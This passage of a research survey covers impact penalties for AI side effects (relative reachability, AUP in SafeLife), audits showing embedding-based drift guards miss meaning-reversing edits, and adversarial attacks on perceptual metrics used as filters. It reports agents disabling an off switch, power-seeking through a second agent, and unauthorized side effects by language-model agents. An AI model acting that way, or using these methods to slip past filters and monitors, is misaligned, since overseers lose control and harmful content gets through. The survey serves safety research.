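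Another commenter objected that Turner's account requires more information than state distance does, because an agent can't work out how much it has reduced people's attainable utility without knowing what they want. One reply was that small errors about human values may do less damage in an impact measure than in a goal the agent maximizes. Turner answered that the essay explains why people find events impactful but doesn't yet cover what to build.

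### Counting the states that remain reachable

Krakovna and colleagues replace physical difference with a measure of what the agent can still bring about. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a deterministic world, this equals γ^N, where N is the number of steps on the shortest route from x to y, or 0 if there is no route. The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s; b), which measures how hard it is to return from the present state s to the baseline b. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as return becomes impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another hundred.

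Relative reachability corrects this by looking at every state that the agent might want to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big( R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0 \big)$$

For each state in S, the set of all possible states, the formula measures how much less reachable that state is from the present state than from the baseline. It ignores gains in reachability and averages the result over all states, so the penalty grows with the number of options the agent destroys.

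In one test, the agent's shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the side. The agent can push it back, but then ends up on the other side of the box. The agent can't exactly restore the starting state after either move, so the simple measure gives both the maximum penalty. With that measure, the agent took the shorter route for every baseline, while with relative reachability it took the longer one.

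Ignoring gained options has a drawback, which appeared in a further test where an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for lost options disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gained options left it alone.

Relative reachability also requires a lot of computation, because the exact version compares all pairs of states, and it treats every state as equally worth reaching. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, which would make the measure depend on human values again.

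### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner developed with colleagues, looks at a set of goals instead of every possible state. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

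R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s. The designer adds n auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary and which the agent need not pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. ∅ stands for doing nothing, so the second Q-value is a stepwise inaction baseline. As before, λ sets the penalty's strength.

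Suppose the agent could collect 20 units for an auxiliary goal if it waited, but only 14 if it first smashed a crate. If this is the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for smashing the crate is 6λ. An action that raised the figure to 26 would receive the same penalty, because the formula takes the absolute difference. Penalizing gains is meant to discourage the agent from acquiring power, which would make many goals easier at once.

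Changes that the agent can easily reverse cost little. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from each of two states to the other in at most k steps, the values attainable from them differ by no more than

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

for any goal whose reward lies between 0 and 1 at each step. With γ = 0.97, the value in their experiments, no such goal can be worth more than about 33. A change that the agent can undo in one step alters the attainable value by at most 1, and one that takes ten steps to undo alters it by at most 8.8. A plain state distance has no such property. It can charge the same for pushing a crate aside as for wedging it permanently in a corner.

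Protecting arbitrary goals could protect the ones people care about because destructive actions tend to make many goals harder at once. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* offers a more formal reason. If an agent will learn its true objective only later, it does best in the meantime by trading off its current reward against its ability to complete a range of future tasks.

The two views are mathematically closer than Turner's essay suggests. Naiff and Goel write AUP's penalty as a distance between two vectors whose entries are Q-values rather than features of the state. In the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner defines a closely related distance and proves that it is a metric on states. The disagreement is therefore about whether the vector should describe the state or list the values attainable from it. In *Calibrating Conservatism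 for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati keep the form of the penalty but instead fill the vector with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models.

### The SafeLife experiment

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, an environment from *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) that is based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent moves through the grid, adding and removing living cells, and earns points for building patterns on marked squares or for removing red cells. Its reward does not protect the fragile green patterns nearby, which represent everything a designer might forget to mention.

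Wainwright and Eckersley had already tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In levels with spawners, which keep producing new living cells at random, this penalty gave agents an incentive to destroy the spawners so that the board would stop changing. This is another example of the interference problem.

Turner and colleagues used four tasks. Three were static, meaning nothing changed unless the agent disturbed it. In two of these, the agent built patterns, and one task had more green cells than the other. In the third, it removed red cells. In the fourth, it built patterns on levels with spawners. For each task, the team usually generated four sets of eight levels, trained each type of agent five times on every set, and measured it on the same levels.

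The side effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the level had run without the agent. It is a Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. A perfect score is zero, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4. The agents never saw this score. It is also a distance between states, but it covers only the cells that the experimenters had decided were important.

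The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty and an agent penalized for roughly the total difference between the current cells and the starting cells.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | AUP's task reward, compared with the unpenalized agent's | Plain state-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
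| Build patterns, static, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Remove red cells, static | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The plain penalty did well on side effects in the static tasks partly because of how the experiment was scored. When nothing else moves, counting changed cells nearly calculates the side effect score itself. Agents under this penalty earned less reward because it also penalized harmless changes, such as moving a crate that they could put back. With spawners on the board, the agent didn't cause most of the changes, and it wandered erratically.

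AUP's clearest win therefore came in the most lifelike task, but the comparison was limited. The plain penalty used a starting-state baseline and raw cell values, both weak choices. Turner and colleagues did not test a state distance with an inaction baseline or a distance between learned embeddings, so the result does not show that every state distance would fail with spawners. AUP's results also varied a good deal between sets of levels. In a separate test, AUP tended to cause more side effects as the number of training levels increased, although even its worst configuration caused fewer than the unpenalized agent.

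### The encoder inside AUP

AUP relied on a learned representation in this experiment, because its only auxiliary goal was the output of an encoder. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. Turner and colleagues used the screens it saw to train an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each screen and a decoder network tries to reconstruct it. Their encoder compressed the whole screen into a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to maximize that number. A separate network then learned the Q-values for this goal over a million steps. The agent trained on the AUP reward for the remaining 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

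Turner and colleagues were surprised that one such goal was enough. They suspect that the values attainable for different goals rise and fall together, so damage that lowers one usually lowers another. AUP had needed about five goals in an earlier, small grid world, but using four or eight worked poorly in SafeLife. Longer encodings also tended to produce more side effects, presumably because the agent learned the resulting goals less well. When the team replaced the encoder with a random projection of the screen, AUP achieved little on the static tasks but still removed 48% of the side effects on tasks with spawners. The content of the encoding may therefore matter less than expected, at least for damage as widespread as a broken pattern.

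AUP measures how high the agent could push the encoder's output later, whereas a representation distance compares the outputs for two states. A change that leaves the current output the same can still incur a penalty under AUP if it limits what the agent can do afterwards. But if a detail has no effect on the output now or later, AUP cannot register it through the goal of raising that output.

Turner and Ratzlaff announced the results in an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper (TurnTrout and nealeratzlaff, 2020). A commenter, adamShimi, suspected the method would miss small but important changes, such as the killing of one person in a world with many. The autoencoder would probably not pick up the detail, so the Q-values would barely differ and the penalty would be small. Turner replied that they did not understand the autoencoder well enough to predict more than that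 smaller changes in attainable utility would be harder to detect. Turner thought distance in space would be a bigger problem, since a robot's effect on something a mile away might not show up in any of its auxiliary values. Neither cited a test, and the SafeLife scores don't settle the matter, because every green pattern counts about equally and none is both tiny and vital.

Another commenter pointed out that preserving an agent's ability to pursue random goals doesn't preserve anyone else's. Turner agreed, but hoped that an agent that kept its own options open and let people direct it would preserve people's options too. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that the options AUP protects are the agent's own. This is a serious gap between the method and Turner's theory of impact, which concerns what people can achieve. A cleaning robot that alters a patient's dose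 can still do everything it could do before, so AUP might barely penalize it.

State distance has an advantage here because it counts changes to the world whether or not they affect the agent's abilities. It also has this advantage when the agent acts through others. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent penalized for gaining power could build a second agent to gain the power instead. AUP may miss this because it measures only the first agent's abilities, but a measure of the state of the world would include whatever the second agent did.

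Recent work on language-model agents often specifies the harm directly, and in the following two studies the researchers could define it in advance. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compared what agents did with what the user had authorized, and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one team that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in the cases designed to tempt the agents, while the share of requests they granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

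## Small changes that reverse the meaning

A distance can miss a serious change even when nobody is searching for its errors. Written instructions and records are an obvious place to look for such misses, because changing one word or digit can reverse what people do next. Developers already use text distances to make decisions in working software, and Frias audited the outcomes.

### Wording as a confounder

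Many agent systems contain a gate that embeds two texts and compares their cosine similarity with a fixed threshold. LangChain, a toolkit for building such systems, has a filter that discards a document as redundant when its similarity to another reaches 0.95. LlamaIndex, a similar toolkit, has a grader that accepts an answer as correct at 0.8. The audit mainly examined a drift guard in a deployed system, which is meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means what the original did. The guard is triggered when the similarity falls below 0.60.

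Frias argues that these gates mostly measure differences in wording, which are often smaller when the meaning reverses than when it stays the same. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all the words. The audit measured overlap in wording with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap with the original was about 0.72 for naturally written reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements.

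Wording is therefore a confounder, because a test built from naturally written examples can't show whether an encoder responds to the words or to the decision. Frias separated the two with a 2×2 design. Each original text has variants that keep or reverse the decision, in nearly the same words or in mostly different ones. The table shows the four combinations for an invented instruction, "Keep the fire door shut during visiting hours".

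| | Nearly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Keep the fire door closed during visiting hours | While guests are here, nobody may open the emergency exit |
| Opposite decision | Keep the fire door open during visiting hours | While guests are here, leave the emergency exit ajar |

The real corpus had 80 pairs, ten in each cell for each of two tasks. One task was to determine whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was to determine whether a constraint survived a rewrite. Frias ran nine encoder configurations on the pairs, including the one used in the deployed guard.

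The audit scores encoders by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one pair of texts with the same decision and one pair with opposite decisions, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the same-decision pair has the higher similarity, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{sim}_{\text{same}} > \text{sim}_{\text{opposite}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{sim}_{\text{same}} = \text{sim}_{\text{opposite}})$$

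A value of 1 means the encoder always orders such pairs correctly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always orders them backwards. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so it measures whether any threshold could work well.

Frias first compared only sentences that reversed the meaning in similar words with sentences that kept it in different words, as a naturally written test would. AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never above 0.04. When Frias used all four combinations of meaning and wording and held wording constant, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815. The deployed configuration was near chance, at 0.535 and 0.440.

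The confounder also misled Frias. An early headline claim was that reversing a text's meaning moves its embedding much less than restating it does. This held in all 180 comparisons, but Frias had not matched the wording in them. Once Frias did, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. Some of the older evidence that embeddings can't represent negation may have the same flaw.

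### A guard that raised no alarm

Frias then tested the deployed guard on 56 edits that broke an instruction's meaning. A separate session, with no access to the earlier texts or the code, wrote 30 of them. The guard raised no alarm for any of the 56. Their cosine similarities ran from 0.832 to 0.9997, all far above the 0.60 threshold below which the guard raises an alarm. One edit changed "withhold" the study drug to "administer" it, and its similarity was 0.9608.

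The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved everything it received. Changing the threshold would hardly have helped. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.573. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad edits caught and the share of faithful rewrites approved, so approving everything scores 0.5.

For each kind of edit, the table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a faithful rewrite scores higher than a harmful one.

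| Kind of edit | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening an obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changing a quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleting a constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The guard did worse on weakened obligations and changed quantities than on negation, even though negation has the worst reputation. The result for quantities is consistent with the near-chance scores that Deng and colleagues found when two answers differed only in a number. The dose edit in the hospital example is this kind of change.

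A penalty based on this encoder would have the same problem. With 1 − cosine as the distance, the penalty for changing "withhold" to "administer" would be 0.039λ. The faithful rewrite farthest from its original had a cosine of 0.869, so its penalty would be 0.131λ. Harmless rephrasing could therefore incur more than three times the penalty for reversing the instruction, whatever the value of λ.

Frias tried two repairs that keep the threshold. Replacing the encoder with one that had done well in the balanced test gave scores of 0.485 and 0.433 on the two sets of edits, where 0.5 is chance. Making the gate account for word overlap gave 0.750 on the first set but 0.533 on the second, which was written separately. A team that tested this version only on its own examples would probably have shipped it. The relation between wording and meaning differed between the sets, with overlap for faithful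 rewrites ranging from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second.

The study is small, with ten pairs per cell, so most of the individual confidence intervals include chance. One annotator labelled the pairs, one language model wrote them in the style of a single project, and Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. Sampling error is still unlikely to explain the guard's failure, since no edit came close to the threshold, but other encoders and kinds of text could give different results.

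*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar result. It converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, changed one element of each graph and turned the graph back into text. It then tested whether 29 encoders placed the original closer to a true paraphrase than to the altered sentence. Encoders failed in 31% of cases when the change swapped a word for its opposite, 29% when it added a negation and 21% when it exchanged two roles, as in "the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger".

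The wording of the paraphrases also affected scores. On a dataset whose paraphrases kept most of the original words, 20 of the 29 encoders scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of accuracy. Every encoder did worse on a dataset with freer paraphrases, where the best scored only 0.80. The encoders' ranking also agreed only moderately with their ranking on MTEB, the standard benchmark for text embeddings, so an encoder's place on a general leaderboard is a weak guide to whether it will register a reversal.

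### What the better encoders can register

Frias's study also contains good evidence for the more optimistic view, because its two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, responded to the decision as well as to the words. When reversals and paraphrases had the same high overlap with the original, these encoders separated them with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.895 on the hypothesis task, and 0.79 and 0.82 on the constraint task. The confidence interval for the highest figure is wide, from 0.73 to 1.00, but 8 of the 18 such comparisons were clearly better than chance.

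Turning this into a working gate is harder. The best thresholds for texts in similar words and texts in different words differed by 0.11 to 0.56, and a gate has no information about which case applies. At the thresholds Frias found in use, balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.70. A penalty has no threshold, but it has to compare the same kinds of change. An agent will rephrase many documents during ordinary work, and a distance that orders changes correctly only when they alter the wording equally will still penalize the rephrasing too heavily.

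### Information that cosine similarity drowns out

Why would an encoder respond to a reversal and yet give it so little weight? Cosine similarity adds up contributions from every dimension of the embedding, and most of them concern topic and phrasing. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how much each dimension contributes to telling a negation from a paraphrase. Let t, p and n be the embeddings of a text, its paraphrase and its negation, all scaled to length one. Then

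$$\cos(t,p) - \cos(t,n) = \sum_k v_k, \qquad v_k = t_k\,(p_k - n_k)$$

A dimension with a large positive v places the paraphrase closer than the negation. Cao averaged v over training examples and gave each dimension a weight that grows exponentially with its average, without changing the encoder.

Eight widely used encoders were tested on picking the true paraphrase from three sentences that combined negations with opposites. They averaged 59%, against 33% for guessing. Weights fitted on only 200 examples raised this to 74%, so the embeddings already contained much of the information. But the weights transferred poorly between kinds of negation. Those fitted on sentences with a simple "not" improved the harder test by only 2.4 points. A designer would therefore have to know which kind of reversal to expect.

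Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, traced the loss of negation in CLIP. For many objects, they ranked photographs by their similarity to "a X" and to "no X". The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.94, so a search for pictures with no umbrella tends to return pictures with umbrellas.

To find out where the negation went, they split the caption's embedding t into a part that lies along the embedding of the object's name and a remainder at right angles to it. The score for an image with embedding v splits in the same way:

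$$v \cdot t = v \cdot t_{\text{object}} + v \cdot t_{\text{rest}}$$

The first term rises when the object is in the picture. The second term, the remainder, reflects the word "no" but varies too little to change the ranking. A picture without the object ranked above one with it only 12% of the time by the full score, but 68% of the time by the remainder alone. For "neither A nor B", however, the remainder also favoured pictures that contained the objects, so amplifying it would not help.

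Alshehri and colleagues repeated the test on "no X" with five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned, mostly to handle negation. The best of them ranked the pictures correctly 19% of the time. The figure rose to 88.7% with a method that uses CLIP only to estimate the probability that the object is present and applies the "no" outside the network, by subtracting that probability from one. Someone has to specify the object first, just as a user of TPIPS has to name the aspect to compare.

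This weakness also appears in models that embed text and audio together. *The Sound of Absence*, a 2026 study, found that negating a sound in a query moved one model's embedding only 12% as far as naming a different sound did.

### Training encoders on negation

Re-weighting doesn't change the encoder, but developers can also train it to place sentences farther from their negations. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had a language model negate each of about 31,000 sentences in four ways and hedge it in two. They then fine-tuned MPNet, a popular text encoder, to move each sentence closer to its hedged versions and away from its negated ones. Fine-tuning lowered the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39.

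Retraining the encoder MPNet raised its average score on four negation benchmarks from 32 to 54. In one of them, the encoder is given two questions and two documents that differ in a negation, and succeeds only if it ranks the documents correctly for both questions. MPNet succeeded 8% of the time before retraining, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and 41% afterward, so it still failed on most pairs. Its average on general benchmarks dropped by less than two points, but its score for finding relevant documents fell from 43 to 36.

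Truong and colleagues counted hedges as small changes. "I will probably go to school" is closer to "I will go to school" than "I will not go" is. But turning "must" into "should" is also a hedge, and it was one of the edits that Frias's guard registered worst. Frias cites this training data as something to build on, yet training that moves hedged sentences closer to their originals may also shrink the distance between a safety instruction and a weakened version of it. Whether a hedge is harmless depends on what someone will do with the sentence, and the training data did not include that information.

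### Photographs that CLIP places close together

A similar problem occurs with images. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large collections of ordinary pictures for pairs with a CLIP cosine similarity above 0.95 but a similarity below 0.6 in DINOv2, a later version of DINO. They called these CLIP-blind pairs. Nobody had altered the pictures to fool CLIP, and people can easily see the differences. The team wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of the pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% correctly.

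The differences fell into nine groups, including direction, quantity, position, the state of an object and text in the picture. To test other encoders, Tong and colleagues assembled 15 pairs per group with captions, and counted a pair as solved if the encoder matched both images to the right captions. The CLIP model used in the search solved 19% of the pairs, partly because of how the team had selected them. The selection doesn't explain the other encoders' scores, and the best of those encoders solved only 39%. A model with five billion parameters solved 33%, so size helped less than one might expect. No encoder got above 27% on text or 40% on quantity, the two groups most similar to an altered medication chart.

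Later methods have improved these scores without solving the problem. In *un²CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator that reconstructs a picture from its CLIP embedding. Anything missing from the reconstruction is probably missing from the embedding, so they kept the generator fixed and retrained the encoder to make the reconstructions more accurate. This raised the original CLIP model's score from 19.3% to 32.6%, still below the 37.8% that SigLIP, a newer encoder of the same general type, had reached without this retraining. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) aligned CLIP with DINOv2 and gained two to three points. Scores for single groups are very rough because one pair is worth 6.67 points (*Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, 2026).

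Matching captions is also a different task from measuring the distance between two images, and it can understate how much information an image embedding contains. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes scenes in which a red sphere sits among objects that share either its colour or its shape. CLIP failed to match them to the right captions, but a simple classifier trained on its image embeddings could detect the sphere. This doesn't make the distance reliable, because the similarities above 0.95 were between the images themselves.

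DINOv2 does register the differences in these pairs, so a designer could compute distances with both encoders and use the larger one. That would catch changes that only one encoder misses, but also cause more false alarms. Changes that both miss would still go undetected, and the search could not find them because it used DINOv2 to determine which pictures were different. The method for finding controversial faces had a similar limit.

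### Giving one model both versions

Comparing two finished vectors may lose the detail, so a designer could instead give a single model both inputs and ask what has changed. Frias recommends this direction, but only for kinds of edit that the model has been shown to catch. The first attempt used a small language model trained to read two sentences together and decide whether one follows from or contradicts the other. It failed, with an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set of edits but 0.533 (interval 0.36 to 0.71) on the separately written set.

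A model of the same type did well as a filter in *Sentence Smith*, which kept only the altered sentences that the model rated as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of these and found a changed meaning in at least 98%. So when such a model flags a contradiction with high confidence, it is usually right. But this check doesn't show how many changed sentences the model failed to flag, and an impact penalty that relied on the model would miss those changes.

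Today's leading models are far more capable and seldom fail at simple text tasks, but they have more trouble with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers. Errors about position, direction or a path made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. CLIP tends to miss these kinds of differences too.

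Models did worst on the visual questions, where people did best, and reading text in a picture was among the hardest tasks for models but among the easiest for people. A human supervisor might therefore trust a model most on the comparisons where it is least reliable. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

Extra reasoning does little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, its reliability score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. Asking a model the same question several times helps with some errors, but about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Consulting a second model may not help, because models tend to fail on the same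 questions. In one group of four closely related spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one.

In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with an altered key condition. A model that compares two versions of a routine instruction could overlook an altered word in the same way, although having both side by side should make the word easier to find.

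This evidence is indirect because the questions did not ask for a comparison between two states of the world. Error rates on everyday questions are also probably lower, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. A separate model sorted the errors by cause, though a second model agreed with it on 84% of cases and classified 72% of the errors as visual.

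A model that takes both inputs may still depend on an encoder to represent images. Tong and colleagues found that two early vision-language models built on CLIP did badly on the same groups of differences as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Those models date from 2023 and current ones are much better, but a later comparison still can't recover a detail that the image encoder has discarded.

For now, joint judging looks more dependable when the state of the world is available as text. Kelly and colleagues also gave models groups of four closely related questions, tried each question four times, and counted how often all 16 answers in a group were correct. The nine best models achieved this on 83% to 97% of the text-only groups and 64% to 89% of those with images. In the hospital room, a model comparing two versions of the electronic medication record would probably notice the change from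 10 mg to 70 mg more reliably than one comparing two camera images of the chart.

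## Imperceptible perturbations and metrics trained to resist them

The misses described so far occurred in ordinary text and photographs. Someone can also deliberately make a metric err on almost any image, using changes that people barely see. These changes are called adversarial perturbations, and they are found by searching for small changes to an input that make a network err. They became known for fooling image classifiers, but they also work on perceptual metrics, which rely on the same kinds of network.

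### How researchers set up an attack

An attack needs an objective and a limit on how far the image may change. Let x be an image, δ the perturbation added to it, and φ̂ the embedding scaled to length one. To raise the distance between an image and its own perturbed copy, Croce and colleagues solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big\| \hat\varphi(x+\delta) - \hat\varphi(x) \big\|^2$$

To lower the distance between x and a different image y, they solve

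$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big\| \hat\varphi(x+\delta) - \hat\varphi(y) \big\|^2$$

Lowering a distance produces a miss, which would help someone get a banned picture past a filter. Raising a distance produces a false alarm, which can help someone hide a copy of a protected picture from a duplicate search.

The limit ε takes two common forms. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value of each pixel, usually at 4/255 or 8/255, where 255 is the full range of brightness. An ℓ2 limit caps the length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a perturbation of length 3 can shift every value by about 2/255. The attacker can also use the same length to turn three pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

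On a 2AFC dataset, the attacker perturbs one image of a triplet until the metric picks the other variant. Researchers keep the original human answer, assuming that people would not notice the perturbation. The score under attack can therefore fall well below the 50% expected from guessing, and a score of 0% means the attack succeeded every time. In most of these tests, the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate how each colour value affects the distance, so the results represent a worst case.

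The assumption that people wouldn't notice these perturbations needs checking. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, notes that a pixel limit alone doesn't show how much a perturbation distorts a picture. Its attacked images had an average LPIPS distance from the originals of 0.09 at a limit of 8/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. But LPIPS can itself be attacked, so *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures.

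### Early attacks on LPIPS and DreamSim

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) made the first systematic comparison. They took the 12,227 BAPPS cases on which people agreed unanimously and perturbed the variant closer to the reference, trying to make each metric rank it as the farther one. With a limit of about 4/255, a standard attack reversed 78% of the correct judgements made by the AlexNet version of LPIPS and 88% of those made by the VGG version. It reversed only 24% for plain pixel distance, which agrees with people much less often. DISTS, a learned metric designed to tolerate small differences in texture, was about as accurate as LPIPS, but the attack reversed only 21% of its correct judgements. Changing a single pixel out of 4,096 reversed 82% of the AlexNet version's correct judgements and 67% of those made by DISTS.

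An attacker doesn't always need access to the metric. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 perturbed images using only the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then tested them on 18 other metrics and variants. The strongest combination of warping and pixel changes reversed between 10% and 43% of the judgements those metrics had got right. Metrics with different designs therefore share some weaknesses, which limits how much a designer gains by checking one metric against another.

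Attacks can also make a metric assign a large distance to two nearly identical pictures. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) changed colour values by at most 5% of their range, which raised the LPIPS distance between almost every test image and its original above 0.5. Earlier research had treated 0.5 as a level at which people can see the difference.

DreamSim agrees with people far more often on NIGHTS, but it was no safer. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) perturbed the reference images in NIGHTS triplets. DreamSim's agreement with people fell from 96.16% to 46.27% when the perturbations had an ℓ2 length of 0.5, to 16.66% at a length of 1 and to 0.93% at a length of 2. In a separate test on 500 photographs, perturbations of length 1 raised the average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its copy from 0 to about 0.6. Unperturbed pictures at similar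 distances from an original showed plainly different things.

DreamSim joins the embeddings of three encoders, but this did not protect it from attack. At a perturbation length of 0.5, two of the encoders kept 72% and 82% agreement when attacked alone, well above DreamSim's 46%, while the third kept 30%. Cosine distance on a joined embedding adds up the contributions of all three parts, so an attacker who can move one part a long way may not need to shift the others.

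### CLIP and DINO, before and after robust training

Croce and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison, covering four standard CLIP models and DINO. Without an attack, these encoders agreed with people on 82% to 90% of NIGHTS triplets. Adversarial perturbations of at most 4/255 to the reference image reduced agreement to 1% or less on NIGHTS and 0.1% or less on BAPPS.

Training on more human judgements hardly improved robustness to attack. After tuning on NIGHTS, three of the standard CLIP models agreed with people on about 95% of ordinary triplets, but still scored at most 0.5% under attack. This is evidence against the view that metrics will become reliable as developers collect more human data.

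Adversarial training works differently. During training, a search finds perturbations that fool the current network, and the network then learns to give the right output anyway. To build R-LPIPS, Ghazanfari, Garg and their colleagues repeated the usual training of LPIPS on BAPPS but perturbed one of the two variants at each step. Croce and colleagues instead started from whole encoders and did not use human similarity judgements. One of their methods, FARE, minimizes

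$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| \varphi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \varphi(x+\delta) \big\|^2$$

where φ_orig is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the one in training. The new encoder learns to give a perturbed image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. Another method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to keep naming the object in a perturbed photograph correctly, so it needs labels.

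The table shows the percentage agreement with people that Croce and colleagues measured. The attacks perturb the reference image by at most 4/255. LipSim is a metric with a mathematical guarantee, explained below. The BAPPS scores are not directly comparable with those Wang and colleagues reported.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
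| CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| CLIP with FARE, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

Robust training usually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat, but here it improved agreement with people as well as robustness. Agreement on NIGHTS rose by 3 to 7 points for most of the CLIP models and by less than one point for DINO. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses faint patterns that mean nothing to people and leaves features such as shape, which people also rely on. This supports the optimists, since resisting attack and matching human judgement may partly be the same property.

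The robust encoders did worse on BAPPS, where none exceeded 30.2% under attack, which is below chance. BAPPS variants are often slightly blurred or noisy versions of the same patch, and their distances from the reference are probably so close that even a small shift reverses their order. NIGHTS variants differ more, for instance in pose or layout. Robust training thus protected large distinctions much better than fine ones.

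A weak attack can also make a metric look more robust than it is. In the original R-LPIPS evaluation, standard LPIPS lost at most about 15 points to perturbations limited to 8/255. Later attacks at half that limit reduced the scores of comparable metrics to zero and that of R-LPIPS to 7%, though they perturbed the reference image instead of a variant. Croce and colleagues therefore checked whether their own attack was strong enough. Running it for longer barely reduced the robust encoders' scores, and an attack that used only the metric's outputs did no better. Sufficiently large perturbations reduced the scores to zero, as expected if the attack works properly.

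### Hiding unsafe images from a filter

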